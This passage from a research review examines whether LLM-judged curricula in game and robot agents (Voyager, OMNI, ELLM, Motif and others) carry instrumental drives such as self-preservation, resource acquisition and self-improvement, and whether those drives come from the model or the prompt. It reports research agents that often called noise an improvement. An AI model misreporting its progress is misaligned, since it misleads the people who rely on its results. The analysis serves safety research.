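A prompt does not always include the reason for an instruction, and Voyager's ban on shelters has at least three possible reasons. In criterion 7, Wang and colleagues say that shelter keeps the player in one place. In a separate prompt, which has GPT-3.5 ask itself useful questions about the game, they rule out questions about building a shelter because such tasks are too hard. Criterion 8 would also exclude building one, because GPT-4 could not check the result.

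The group may have added criterion 7 because GPT-4 kept proposing shelters at night. This would suggest that the model favours self-protection without being asked, and the drive would be both scored and removed. But the group may just as well have expected the problem, since human players often take shelter at night. The prompt is consistent with both explanations. Running Voyager without the rules against shelter and building, and counting how often GPT-4 proposed a shelter after dark, would help to decide between them.

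The same difficulty affects the drives that the group asked for. Voyager collected a full set of iron armour, a shield and an iron sword in all three runs. AutoGPT, told only to explore the world and get as many items as possible, collected none of these in its three runs. Criterion 5 may explain the difference, but AutoGPT also lacked the skill library and the check on success. It found only 11, 22 and 25 kinds of item, so it may not have got far enough to make armour.

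A fair comparison would delete only the explanation of "novel and interesting" from Voyager's prompt. If GPT-4 still sent the player after iron and diamonds, that preference would come at least partly from the model rather than the explanation. Voyager's ablations replace or remove whole parts of the system, and none changes an individual criterion in the prompt. Motif came closer to such a test by trying a prompt without hints about the game.

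### Intelligent Go-Explore

In Voyager, GPT-4 judges tasks, whereas *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) has a model judge the states an agent reaches. It builds on Go-Explore, an older algorithm that keeps an archive of these states. The agent returns to a promising state, explores from there with random actions, and saves any new state that seems worth keeping. This stops it from losing track of good starting points, but researchers had to write rules for what counts as promising or new. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a state could count as new if the agent reached a new place, or a familiar one while carrying more keys than before.

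Lu and colleagues replace these rules with GPT-4, which picks the saved state to return to, chooses the actions to try from there, and decides whether each resulting state is "interestingly new" enough to save. In larger environments, the program saves every state and GPT-4 then removes the uninteresting ones. The agent returns to a state by resetting the simulator, so it doesn't have to find its way back.

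The group tested the agent on three kinds of problem.

- In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Intelligent Go-Explore solved all 100 test problems within 150 operations, and reached that point 70.8% faster than a standard exhaustive search.
- In BabyAI, an agent follows instructions in a small grid of objects and doors that it can see only in part. On the hardest task, putting one object next to another, the agent succeeded in 84% of runs, against 48% for ReAct. With images instead of text, it succeeded in 52%, and no other method passed 8%. On opening a door from text descriptions, it only tied with ReAct, at 64%.
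- TextWorld is a set of text adventures. The agent succeeded in 92% of runs of a cooking game, where the next best method managed 56%. In a maze of 40 rooms with a hidden coin, it succeeded in 88%, and the other methods never found the coin.

The group then replaced GPT-4's choices with simpler ones, one stage at a time. The success rates below come from the Game of 24, the hardest BabyAI task and the cooking game.

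| Change | Game of 24 | BabyAI | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Return to a random saved state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Save every state | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Take random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| All three | 61% | 4% | 0% |

Random actions reduced success the most, but choosing an action mostly requires knowing how to get something done. GPT-4 judges what is interesting in the other two stages, where the losses were smaller. In BabyAI and the cooking game, which had 25 runs per condition, the margins of error are wide, and only the fall from 84% to 48% is large enough for the reported 95% intervals not to overlap. The filter clearly shrank the archive, in BabyAI from about 204 states to 26. So GPT-4's judgment helped the agent concentrate on fewer states, and probably succeed more often, but much of the success came from competent action.

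### What "interestingly new" means there

Lu and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, define their central term in the prompt. A state is interestingly new if it is novel and either relevant to the task or able to lead to "further stepping stones". The most promising state is one likely to lead to a solution or to more new states. Neither definition mentions wealth, safety or equipment.

The mention of stepping stones does introduce an instrumental idea, since a state that leads to many others gives an agent more options, which is close to what Turner and colleagues measure as power. In the coin maze, GPT-4 kept returning to rooms with unexplored exits and dropped rooms once it had used up their exits. Intelligent Go-Explore's prompt therefore includes a preference for open options, but this preference is more abstract than Voyager's preference for rare resources and applies only during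 search.

The game descriptions add more concrete drives. In a treasure hunt with locked doors, Intelligent Go-Explore tells the agent to take the key whenever it can, which is a small instruction to acquire resources. In BabyAI the agent can hold only one object at a time, so it can't hoard. The agent has little reason to preserve itself in any of the games, because even if it fails, for instance by cooking an ingredient the wrong way, the program can return to a saved state and continue.

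Intelligent Go-Explore also states the goal of each game in its prompts. This makes the results hard to use as evidence about open-ended interest, because GPT-4 can rate a state as interesting just because it is closer to the coin or the finished meal. A further experiment removed hints from the prompts, such as the advice not to repeat actions that have no effect. Success fell from 100% to 96% in the Game of 24, from 84% to 68% in BabyAI and from 92% to 72% in the cooking game, so the agent depended only partly on the hints. But the prompts still stated the goal, so we can't tell from this experiment what the agent would have explored without one.

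Lu and colleagues recognise that a model's preferences could distort exploration. They give the example of a model biased against anything purple, which would keep the agent from ever exploring purple states. They saw no such bias in their tests and expect it to be more likely in problems centred on people than in games. They leave the question of what the model finds interesting to future research.

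### Skill libraries since Voyager

Skill libraries have since spread from Minecraft to robots and computer assistants, as the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes. Many of the newer designs keep Voyager's library but rely less on a model's sense of what is interesting. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, let a team of robot agents called RATs practise before anyone gives them a task. They prompt a language model to be exploratory and suggest things to try, and a formula then picks among the suggestions. For a task that applies one skill to one object, the score is

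$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\cdot 4r(1-r),$$

where $n$ is the number of times the robot has tried that skill on that object, and $r$ is a cautious estimate of how often the skill succeeds. An untried combination with a skill that works half the time scores 1. A combination tried eight times, with a skill that works 90% of the time, scores only 0.12. A rare or valuable object gets no extra credit, so a model's taste for such things can enter only through the list of suggestions.

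After this kind of play, RATs succeeded at 43.8% of tasks on one simulated benchmark, compared with 23.2% for an earlier agent that had not played. Part of the difference may come from RATs' better teamwork and more thorough planning, checking and retrying. In a cleaner comparison, the earlier agent received only the library, and its success rate in a different simulator rose by 8.9 percentage points.

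Two other systems also build skills without a judgment of interest. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) ranks practice tasks by a computed reward and drops skills that lead only to trivial tasks. *EvoSkill* (2026) derives new skills by analyzing the agent's failures, and notes that people still write most of the skills that agents use.

Different drives appear in agents that operate computers. *SkillHarness* (2026) has its agent propose goals that fill gaps in its skill library, and attaches to each skill the conditions under which it is safe to use. *GenericAgent* (2026) scores possible tasks on whether they fill thin areas of the library, strengthen frequently used skills, have practical value, and are novel. The second criterion encourages self-improvement, and the third explicitly rewards usefulness. Its designers also forbid any access to system secrets such as passwords, which could give the agent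 more reach, and to its core source code, which could let it change itself. This rule blocks one form of resource acquisition and one form of self-improvement.

*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) is the closest comparison with Voyager. It also keeps a library of skills, but each skill is a small program that rewards an agent for reaching some state, and the agent learns by reinforcement learning. One call to a language model proposes a skill, another writes the program, and a third judges the proposals and accepts at most two at a time. An accepted proposal enters the library only if the agent then makes measurable progress on it.

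Bornemann and colleagues tell the model to propose skills that are new, within reach and useful as steps to later skills. They rule out trivial repetition, such as mining two pieces of wood when the agent can already mine one. They don't mention rare resources or better equipment as signs that a skill is interesting. They don't need Voyager's ban on placing things, because the reward programs read the state of the game directly. Wang and colleagues gave placing torches as an example of a task to avoid, but in one long run Bornemann and colleagues' system invented a skill of walking to the edge of a lit area in a dark mine and putting down a torch.

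On a faster version of Crafter, the trained agent made iron swords and iron pickaxes in over 94% of attempts and mined diamonds in 16%. Its median success rate across the game's 22 achievements was 94.8%, compared with 15.8% for OMNI and 8.1% for the system of Du and colleagues. Much of that lead came from how the programs link skills together, since a version with each skill's steps in a fixed list reached only 38.9%.

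The agent acquired better tools even though the group had removed all mention of the 22 achievements from the model's input and nobody had called such tools interesting. The model may favour technology by default, but the group's instructions could also explain the result. The group had told the model to move on to more complex skills once the agent had learned the simpler ones those depend on, and in Crafter the longest chains of skills lead to iron tools and diamonds.

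Survival and resources do appear in a later prompt, where the model revises skills that often fail. Its instructions include looking for additions that improve survival, navigation or resource management, and making sure the agent gathers enough materials at the start. Here the group asks for instrumental drives for the reason Omohundro and Bostrom gave, that they help with other goals. It keeps a revision only if the agent then succeeds more often. In the long run, the success rate of revised skills rose from 24.3% to 41.0%, mainly because the model had put steps in a better order or added missing ones.

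For that run, the group also kept the player's health above a minimum so that the player would not die early. The library still included skills for drinking water and eating food, including one for eating a snail. The model may have proposed these skills because it judged eating worth learning. But the group also gave the model the game's source code, which includes hunger and thirst, and assigned each proposal a category from a preset list, and either could have prompted these proposals.

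## Experiments in which a model chooses the tasks

Unlike Voyager and Intelligent Go-Explore, most of the systems below train a separate agent by reinforcement learning, and the foundation model only influences what that agent practises. The choice of tasks can still pass a drive on to the agent. An agent that spends its training on eating and drinking will learn to do both, but without such tasks it must learn these skills while working on something else.

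### Goals suggested at every step

Du and colleagues first tested their system, ELLM (short for "Exploring with LLMs"), in the game Crafter. At each step, a program writes a short caption listing what the player can see, what the player is carrying, and any need below its maximum, such as hunger. The prompt adds eight verbs (sleep, eat, attack, chop, drink, place, make and mine) and the question "What do you do?" OpenAI's Codex model then outputs several goals, such as "chop tree" and "drink water".

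After the agent acts, the program writes a second caption for that action. A network called SentenceBERT turns this caption $c$ and each suggested goal $g_i$ into lists of numbers, $E(c)$ and $E(g_i)$. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures the similarity:

$$\Delta(c,g_i)=\frac{E(c)\cdot E(g_i)}{\|E(c)\|\,\|E(g_i)\|}.$$

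The agent's intrinsic reward depends on the best match among the suggested goals and on a threshold $T$:

$$r^{\mathrm{i}}=\begin{cases}\max_i \Delta(c,g_i) & \text{if this is greater than } T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $T$ is 0.5 and Codex has suggested "chop tree" and "drink water". An agent that chops a tree gets a reward of 1, because the caption and the goal are the same. If it cuts grass instead, and "chop grass" has a similarity of 0.6 to "chop tree", it gets 0.6. If it goes to sleep and the highest similarity to either goal is 0.2, it gets nothing, because 0.2 is below $T$. The system also drops any goal the agent has already achieved in the same episode. Without this rule, the agent kept repeating a few easy goals.

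The group made Crafter harder to explore by replacing its all-purpose "do" action with combinations of verbs and nouns. This raised the number of actions from 17 to 260, including useless ones such as drinking a furnace. The table breaks down the goals that Codex suggested and those for which the agent received a reward.

| Kind of goal | Example | Suggested | Rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | chop tree | 64.9% | 66.5% |
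| Out of context | mine stone without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense | mine grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in Crafter | make path | 5.0% | 0% |

The game filters out most suggestions that are impossible or out of context, because the agent can't carry them out. It doesn't filter out silly ones such as "mine grass", which the program counts as achieved if the agent tries it in front of some grass. As a result, almost a third of the rewarded goals were nonsense.

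Even so, the agent unlocked about six of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode without any extrinsic reward. An agent with an exact reward for every sensible goal unlocked about nine, and agents trained to seek novelty unlocked fewer than three. One of the novelty-seeking agents was rewarded for each new combination of verb and noun, sensible or not, and also only once per episode, so the main thing it lacked by comparison was common sense about which combinations were worth trying.

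Du and colleagues then tested whether this experience helped with seven set tasks, such as attacking a cow, mining stone or chopping four trees in a row. They trained a new agent on each task and let the old agent choose half of the new one's exploratory actions. Results varied widely between tasks and runs, but only ELLM had some success on all seven. Training the old agent further on the new task worked badly because it often unlearned useful behaviour, even how to move around.

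In a second environment, a simulated robot had to tidy a room, and a language model gave yes-or-no answers about whether each object belonged in each place. The model identified 88% to 94% of wrong places but only 50% to 88% of right ones, depending on the room. ELLM outperformed the other methods in three of the four rooms during this first phase of training, and its lead was clearest in the two rooms where the model's answers were most accurate.

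The wording of captions also affects the reward. In one version, a trained network wrote the captions in the style of human players, and the agent still learned fairly well. But people described cutting grass by its result, collecting a sapling, so the similarity rule never matched those captions to the goal "chop grass". The rule also rewarded the agent for unachieved goals that shared a word, such as "wood", with the caption. This kind of reward can therefore strengthen or weaken a behaviour for reasons unrelated to the judge's preferences.

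### Food, water and fighting in ELLM

Du and colleagues don't say how many of the suggestions concerned food, water, sleep or defence. Some of them may have come from the prompt, which includes two sample scenes with seven suggestions between them: eat plant, chop tree, attack skeleton, drink water, chop grass, attack cow and place plant. Four of these concern food, water or defence, since cows are food in Crafter. Sleep appears only in the prompt's list of verbs.

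These seven samples made up almost half of the 15 different sensible actions that Codex suggested, and six of them were among the ten that earned the agent a reward. Much of ELLM's emphasis on survival may therefore be copied from the prompt. With only two sample suggestions in the prompt, the agent explored about as well, although the share of sensible suggestions fell to 34.1%. But those two samples were "eat plant" and "attack skeleton", which also concern survival. So the drive is at least partly written into the prompt, and the experiment can't show whether Codex would have favoured survival without such samples.

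The reward is also an odd way to teach an agent to stay alive. A player must drink repeatedly to survive, but under the once-per-episode rule only the first drink is rewarded. An agent would have to learn to drink regularly from the rewards for other goals that staying alive lets it achieve. The group reports achievements but not how long its agents lived, so we can't tell whether they learned this.

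Codex also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone and therefore to make every better tool. The argument about general-purpose means would lead one to expect a model to suggest a tool that is useful for so many goals. Du and colleagues attribute such gaps to missing knowledge about the game and warn that the gaps can permanently keep an agent from learning a key skill. The sample suggestions may have contributed, since none of them uses the verb "make".

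### Learning progress with a filter for boredom

OMNI, Zhang and colleagues' system, uses a fixed list of tasks in Crafter and gives the agent a reward of 1 when it completes the current task. The judge affects only how often the agent practises each task, not the reward.

OMNI first calculates learning progress. At regular intervals, it tests the agent on every task and corrects the success rate $s$ for luck, using the success rate $s_{\mathrm{rand}}$ of a player that acts at random:

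$$p=\frac{s-s_{\mathrm{rand}}}{1-s_{\mathrm{rand}}}.$$

Two moving averages then follow $p$. The first, $p_{\mathrm{recent}}$, moves a tenth of the way towards $p$ after each test. The second, $p_{\mathrm{gradual}}$, moves a tenth of the way towards the first, so it lags behind. If the two are far apart, the agent's success rate has changed recently. Before comparing them, OMNI applies a function that magnifies differences between low success rates:

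$$f(p)=\frac{0.9\,p}{p+0.1\,(1-2p)},\qquad \mathrm{LP}=\left|f(p_{\mathrm{recent}})-f(p_{\mathrm{gradual}})\right|.$$

A gap between 0% and 10% gives a learning progress of 0.5, while a gap between 80% and 90% gives about 0.015. The agent therefore mostly practises tasks it has only just begun to manage. Because OMNI takes the absolute value, the agent also practises tasks it is forgetting.

Suppose there are four tasks. The agent has always failed at two of them, making a wooden pickaxe and collecting five pieces of wood, but in the latest test it succeeds at each half the time. A random player never succeeds at either. For both tasks, $p$ is 0.5, so $p_{\mathrm{recent}}$ rises to 0.05 and $p_{\mathrm{gradual}}$ to 0.005. The function turns these into 0.321 and 0.043, and their difference, 0.278, is the learning progress. Learning progress is zero on the other two tasks, which are collecting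 one piece of wood, which the agent has long mastered, and collecting a diamond, which it has never done.

OMNI subtracts the mean from the four values and divides by their standard deviation, which gives 1, 1, −1 and −1. A sigmoid function maps these to values between 0 and 1 (0.73, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.27), and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. If the judge classes collecting five pieces of wood as boring, OMNI multiplies that task's weight by 0.001 and rescales all four.

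| Task | Learning progress alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 36.6% | 57.6% |
| Collect five pieces of wood | 36.6% | 0.06% |
| Collect one piece of wood | 13.4% | 21.2% |
| Collect a diamond | 13.4% | 21.2% |

OMNI first puts the task at which the agent succeeds most often in the interesting group. GPT-3 then picks out the remaining tasks that are boring for an agent that can already do this one. OMNI repeats these steps with the unsorted task that has the highest success rate until every task is sorted. A task therefore counts as interesting if GPT-3 has not judged it boring given the tasks already in the group, and GPT-3 never ranks tasks by worth.

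The prompt for Crafter contains three worked examples, and in all of them a task is boring exactly when it asks the agent to repeat, one or more times, something it already does well. After "collect wood", for instance, collecting two or three pieces is boring, but collecting three drinks is interesting. No example shows a new task that is boring because it is pointless. OMNI's bias against hoarding is therefore written into the prompt. GPT-3 might have given the same answers without these examples, but the experiment doesn't test that.

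### What the agents learned

For the main Crafter experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as making three stone swords, and 1,023 that are out of reach. The out-of-reach tasks serve only as distractions, and the program always records a success rate of zero for them. An agent that chooses tasks at random wastes about 91% of its practice on these.

BabyAI, the second environment, has 1,364 tasks, each made up of one to five instructions, such as opening a door and then picking up a ball. The third, a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, has an unlimited number of tasks, and GPT-4 proposes new ones. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20%, or 60% in the kitchen.

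| Environment | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI's agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them. Skills probably carried over, since an agent that can make one iron pickaxe has most of the skills it needs to make two. On the interesting tasks alone, its average success rate was 78%, against 52% with learning progress only. The BabyAI results are much weaker than the count of learned tasks suggests. Averaged over all tasks, OMNI's success rate was 0.75%, against 0.59% for learning progress.

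The kitchen results are also hard to interpret as evidence about interestingness. The two comparison agents practised random combinations of object states with up to ten stages, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Most of these were too hard. GPT-4 had information about which tasks the agent could and couldn't do, and the prompt asked it for tasks that were learnable as well as interesting. In one example it proposed picking up a knife and finding the coffee machine, mainly because the agent seemed ready to learn this. The group could also test agents only on tasks that had already come up in training. OMNI's lead of 13 to 2 may therefore be due more to how manageable its tasks were than to how interesting they were.

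### How much judgment the filter needs

Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-3 and GPT-4 with an "oracle", a set of labels they wrote by hand. In Crafter, they labeled the 15 chosen tasks as interesting and the others as boring. In BabyAI, they labeled only the tasks with a single instruction as interesting, because the agents never got much further. Agents trained with the models' judgments did about as well as agents trained with the oracle, and only one of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that foundation models capture key aspects of what people find interesting. More narrowly, the models' judgments matched the researchers' own about which tasks would help an agent learn the most skills. The researchers did not survey anyone else about the tasks.

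A method that needs less computation can do part of GPT-3's job. The group replaced GPT-3 with a program that converts task descriptions into lists of numbers, clusters similar ones, and treats a task as boring if it falls in the same cluster as a known one. This worked as well as GPT-3 when the boring tasks were only numerical repeats, but significantly worse after the group added compound tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. The program treated these longer descriptions as new, whereas GPT-3 could identify them as combinations of two familiar skills. The experiment with compound tasks is therefore better evidence for a foundation model's judgment than the main experiment.

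Another variation supports Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection that a judge may be wrong about what an artificial learner can learn from. The group added synonyms to the list, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 classed them as boring, as most people would. But the agent knew no English and had to learn the meaning of each phrase separately. OMNI's agent learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 learned with learning progress alone. When the group explained in the prompt that the agent doesn't understand synonyms, GPT-3 classed them as interesting and the agent learned 393 tasks. With the oracle, which counted synonyms of the 15 main tasks as interesting, it learned 389.

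A person had to notice and correct this mismatch. In preliminary tests, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also changed their verdicts after analysing the agent's success rates for the synonyms. That is encouraging, but success rates can show only that an agent finds a skill hard to learn, not whether the skill is useful to people but useless to the agent.

### Crafter without hunger

These experiments provide little evidence about self-preservation because the main version of Crafter leaves survival out. Zhang and colleagues considered survival skills off-topic, but four of the 15 interesting tasks are still related to them. One is collecting a drink, which normally keeps the player alive, and three are making swords, although this world has no enemies. The other eleven involve gathering materials, making pickaxes, or placing stone, tables and furnaces. An agent trained on this list will learn to acquire resources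 and improve its tools because the list contains almost nothing else. GPT-3 could filter out repeats, but it could not direct the agent towards a task outside the list, such as exploring a distant lake.

The group also ran a smaller experiment with survival restored, using three runs of 30 million steps instead of ten of 100 million. OMNI again did significantly better than learning progress alone. An agent in this version would need to eat and avoid being killed to finish the longer tasks, so training could induce a survival drive. But the published results are task success rates, and they don't include GPT-3's judgments on eating or fighting, or measurements of how carefully the agents protected themselves.

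Self-improvement is easier to trace because it is a stated goal in the prompts. The Crafter prompt describes a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible. The BabyAI prompt adds the reason that varied skills will prepare the agent for other environments and for whatever people may later ask of it. This is close to the idea, discussed earlier, that a skill is worth learning because it helps with many possible goals. Since the BabyAI prompt supplies that idea, GPT-4's preference for varied skills there can't show whether it would have reached the idea without help.

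### Tasks written as code

Even in OMNI's kitchen, the judge can propose only tasks that use the objects in one room. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) lets a foundation model write the environment as well. A language model describes a new task in words, and another model call turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code builds the scene and specifies how it changes, what earns a reward, when an attempt ends and what counts as success.

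The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn. To create a new task, it picks one from the archive at random, retrieves the most similar ones and asks the language model to propose something new, interesting and learnable. Because the model can consider only a small part of the archive when proposing a task, the system makes a second judgment once the task's code is written. It compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it is judged "boring".

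If the task passes, a simulated robot that can drive, turn and jump tries to learn it, starting with the skills learned on the most similar solved task. If the robot fails, the language model revises the code, for instance by simplifying the scene, before the task enters the archive as a failure. In one run with training, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the second check rejected only one. After they had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, which they also learned to cross.

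To measure what the judge contributes, Faldor and colleagues removed the request for interesting tasks from the prompts and skipped the second check. This made the tasks significantly less diverse. Removing the archive instead also made them less diverse. These results come from three runs in which the group assumed that robots could learn every task. To measure diversity, the group used a program that places tasks with similar descriptions and code close together on a map, then calculated how much of the map the tasks covered. This doesn't measure whether anyone would find the tasks interesting.

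The second measure counts the tasks the system creates that are neither too easy nor too hard, that an agent eventually solves, and that a foundation model rates as interesting compared with those already solved. The full system again scored higher than both reduced versions. This measure is partly circular as a test of the judge, because a version without the judge scores lower when a similar judge rates its tasks as boring. A steadily rising score also doesn't show that people would keep finding the tasks interesting.

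Fifty participants in Faldor and colleagues' study agreed with the system's automatic success check 72.7% of the time about whether a robot had completed its task. This figure provides no evidence about the system's judgments of interestingness. The check's accuracy still matters indirectly, because a mistaken verdict can put an unlearned task in the archive as a basis for later ones.

The tasks the system invented depended heavily on the simulator. In a run of 200 rounds without training, they included kicking balls, delivering objects and crossing difficult ground. The three starting tasks had no moving objects, but later ones added moving platforms and obstacles, buttons and levers. Many of the tasks therefore involve controlling objects, but the robot has no food to find, wealth to keep or better body to build. Each robot also specialises in one task, so it can't accumulate possessions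 from one task to the next.

Some of the code protects the robot. In a task about clearing a building site, the robot loses points for colliding with vehicles, and the attempt ends if it flips over. A search-and-rescue task has similar rules. The language model wrote these rules, but they are weak evidence that it finds self-preservation interesting, because such rules are common in training code for robots and a robot that has flipped over can't complete the task anyway.

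### Watching the agent play

OMNI describes an agent's abilities by its success rates, which can hide how close the agent is to learning something. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) give a foundation model a video of the agents as well. The agents learn to destroy an enemy team in battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. The model watches one battle, reads the win rate and the list of earlier tasks, and chooses the next map and difficulty. The map determines the soldiers on both sides, so the model also chooses the opponents.

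After 16 such choices, the group trained the agents further on three maps they had never seen. The table gives their final win rates over five runs. The last two columns are for agents that started from scratch and agents trained with the better of two methods that choose tasks by a numerical score.

| Unseen battle | Video | Text only | Random tasks | From scratch | Numerical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
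| 10 marines against 11 | 53% | 51% | 49% | 40% | 4% |
| 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 84% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 76% | 21% | 59% | 16% | 3% |

The video made no real difference in the first battle and a very large one in the second. In the third, the version with video clearly beat the text-only version, but its lead over random tasks was within the margin of error. The foundation model was small, with seven billion parameters, and used only about 1% of the computing time. Its success is notable because Faldor and colleagues had found the vision-language models of 2024 too inaccurate to check whether a robot had completed a task.

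To explain the advantage, Pantè and colleagues describe a team that lost every battle but came close to winning. It far outnumbered the enemy before losing to a single remaining opponent. The model chose the same task again, and the win rate rose to about 80%. Under the prompt's rules, however, the model must not repeat an earlier combination of map and difficulty, and must move to an easier level or another map when the win rate is below 30%. The model may have recognised a promising strategy in the video, or it may have failed to follow the instructions. The comparison with the text-only version is better evidence because it covers whole series of choices.

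This prompt also uses "interesting" narrowly, to mean that the next task should be neither redundant nor too difficult. The model could choose only among 12 maps and ten levels of difficulty, so it could not show a preference for wealth or safety. The agents did learn to protect themselves. In one battle, they alternated between retreating and shooting, and moved their most badly damaged soldier to the back. The game induces this survival drive, since a team that loses all its soldiers can't win, and the choice of tasks only helped the agents acquire it.

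### Agents that choose their own experiments

By 2026, language-model agents were also doing research in which they decided what to try next. People still set the overall goal, such as improving a chip design, so these agents are not fully open-ended. But their records show how foundation models choose between a new idea and another attempt at an old one. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) analysed 119 such records from 12 tasks. They used a language model to extract the ideas and experiments from each record and, by majority vote over three answers, to judge which ideas were new.

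The agents often misjudged their own progress. In attempts to train a small language model faster, only 16% of the results they called improvements beat the best result so far. In chip design, the figure was 29%. In the training task, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an improvement that wasn't real. OMNI avoids this problem by measuring success itself and using the judge only to decide what is interesting. An agent that relied on its own impressions for both could spend much of its time on directions that looked promising only because of noise.

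Trying new ideas tended to go with better results. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. In chip design, the fourth and later attempts at the same idea made up 36% of experiments but produced only 10% of the real gains. This fits the assumption behind OMNI's filter that an agent usually learns more from a different task than from another variation of the same task. However, Shi and colleagues analysed existing runs and did not make any agent try more ideas, so better agents may simply have had more good ideas left.

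The balance between new and old ideas depended more on the model than on the task. On a scale where a higher score means more new ideas and less refinement, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.40 and GPT-5.6 averaged 0.16. The model accounted for 36% of the variation between runs and the task for 6%, although the model's share would be about 15% by chance alone. If foundation models differ as much in judging interestingness as these agents did in choosing ideas, replacing the judge could change what an open-ended agent practises, even under the same prompt. None of the OMNI experiments tests this directly, because they used GPT-3 and GPT-4 as judges in different environments and with different prompts.

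No agent in the chip-design tasks used all its time, and half stopped before using a fifth of it. This is slightly surprising, because time is useful for almost any research goal and the agents did not have to acquire it. On every one of these tasks, the best run lasted longer than the worst. Across all the benchmarks, however, the number of steps was unrelated to success, so running longer would not necessarily have helped an agent that had run out of new ideas.

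## Experiments in which a model scores the states

In OMNI, the judge affects only what an agent practises. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses the judge's ratings as the reward itself. Its agents play NetHack, a 1987 game in which a hero explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects gold and equipment. Every game has a new dungeon, deeper levels are more dangerous, and death is final. A NetHack player can starve, grow rich, find better weapons and gain strength with experience, so it can show more of the instrumental drives than a robot in OMNI-EPIC.

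### From preferences to a reward

Motif's first phase collects a language model's preferences between pairs of NetHack screens. The game displays a short message on about 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", and these messages serve as captions. Motif sampled 500,000 pairs from about ten million screens, recorded from agents at various stages of learning to raise the game's score. For each pair, Llama 2, a 2023 language model with 70 billion parameters, described NetHack and the goal of the game, analysed both captions, and chose the one more likely to bring progress towards that goal, or neither. Llama 2 was therefore judging whether an event was promising, and the prompt doesn't contain the word "interesting".

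In the second phase, a much smaller network learns to give each caption a number $r$ that fits these choices. The probability that the judge prefers caption $a$ to caption $b$ depends on the two numbers:

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad r(a)-r(b)=\ln\frac{P(a\succ b)}{1-P(a\succ b)}.$$

Suppose the judge compares the captions "The door opens." and "It's solid stone." 100 times. It prefers the first 80 times, the second 4 times and neither 16 times. Training counts each refusal to choose as half a win for each caption, so the first has 88 wins and the second has 12. The gap between the numbers the network gives them is then $\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2.0. In practice, each caption is compared with many others, and the network is trained to give the numbers that best fit all the comparisons together.

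The gap between two captions reflects how consistently the judge picks one over the other, not how much better it judges that one to be. If Llama 2 almost always chose finding ten gold pieces over finding nine, that gap could be larger than the one between an open door and a stone wall.

Only differences between the numbers matter, so the group shifts and rescales them to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent's reward for a caption $c$ is then

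$$r^{\mathrm{i}}(c)=\begin{cases}r(c)/N(c)^3 & \text{if } r(c)\ge\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the median rating and $N(c)$ is how often the caption has appeared in the current game. In the third phase, an agent learns from this reward by reinforcement learning, with or without the game's own reward.

Suppose the door is rated 1.5, the stone is rated −0.5, and the median is 0. Bumping into stone then earns nothing. The first open door earns 1.5, the second 0.19 and the third 0.06. The agent can't earn more than about 1.8 from this caption in one game, however many doors it opens.

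The count applies to a message's exact wording. "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!" are counted separately, as are messages about finding two gold pieces and finding three. If Llama 2 rated all small finds alike, five finds of different sizes would earn five full rewards, while five finds of the same size would earn the equivalent of about 1.2. The rule therefore discourages repetition in general, but how strongly it discourages hoarding gold depends on the wording of the game's messages.

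### Score and descent

An agent trained on Motif's reward alone reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself, and an agent trained on both did better still. However, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that the score doesn't always match progress towards winning, and relies mainly on a newer measure derived from games that people played.

The group also set tasks in which the game gives a reward only when the agent reaches a certain dungeon level. On the third and fourth levels, agents never succeeded with this reward alone or with an added novelty bonus. Motif's agents made substantial progress with the judged reward alone, and more when it was combined with the game's reward. On the easier task of reaching the second level, Motif learned faster, but the novelty bonus led to a higher final success rate. The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character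 who lives more than five levels down. Motif succeeded in about 30% of attempts, though mostly through a trick involving in-game hallucination.

A control experiment gave the agent a reward of 1 for every message, whatever its content. This version was not competitive with Motif, so Motif's success depended on some indication of which messages mattered, not just on seeking out new ones.

### Why the agent lived longer

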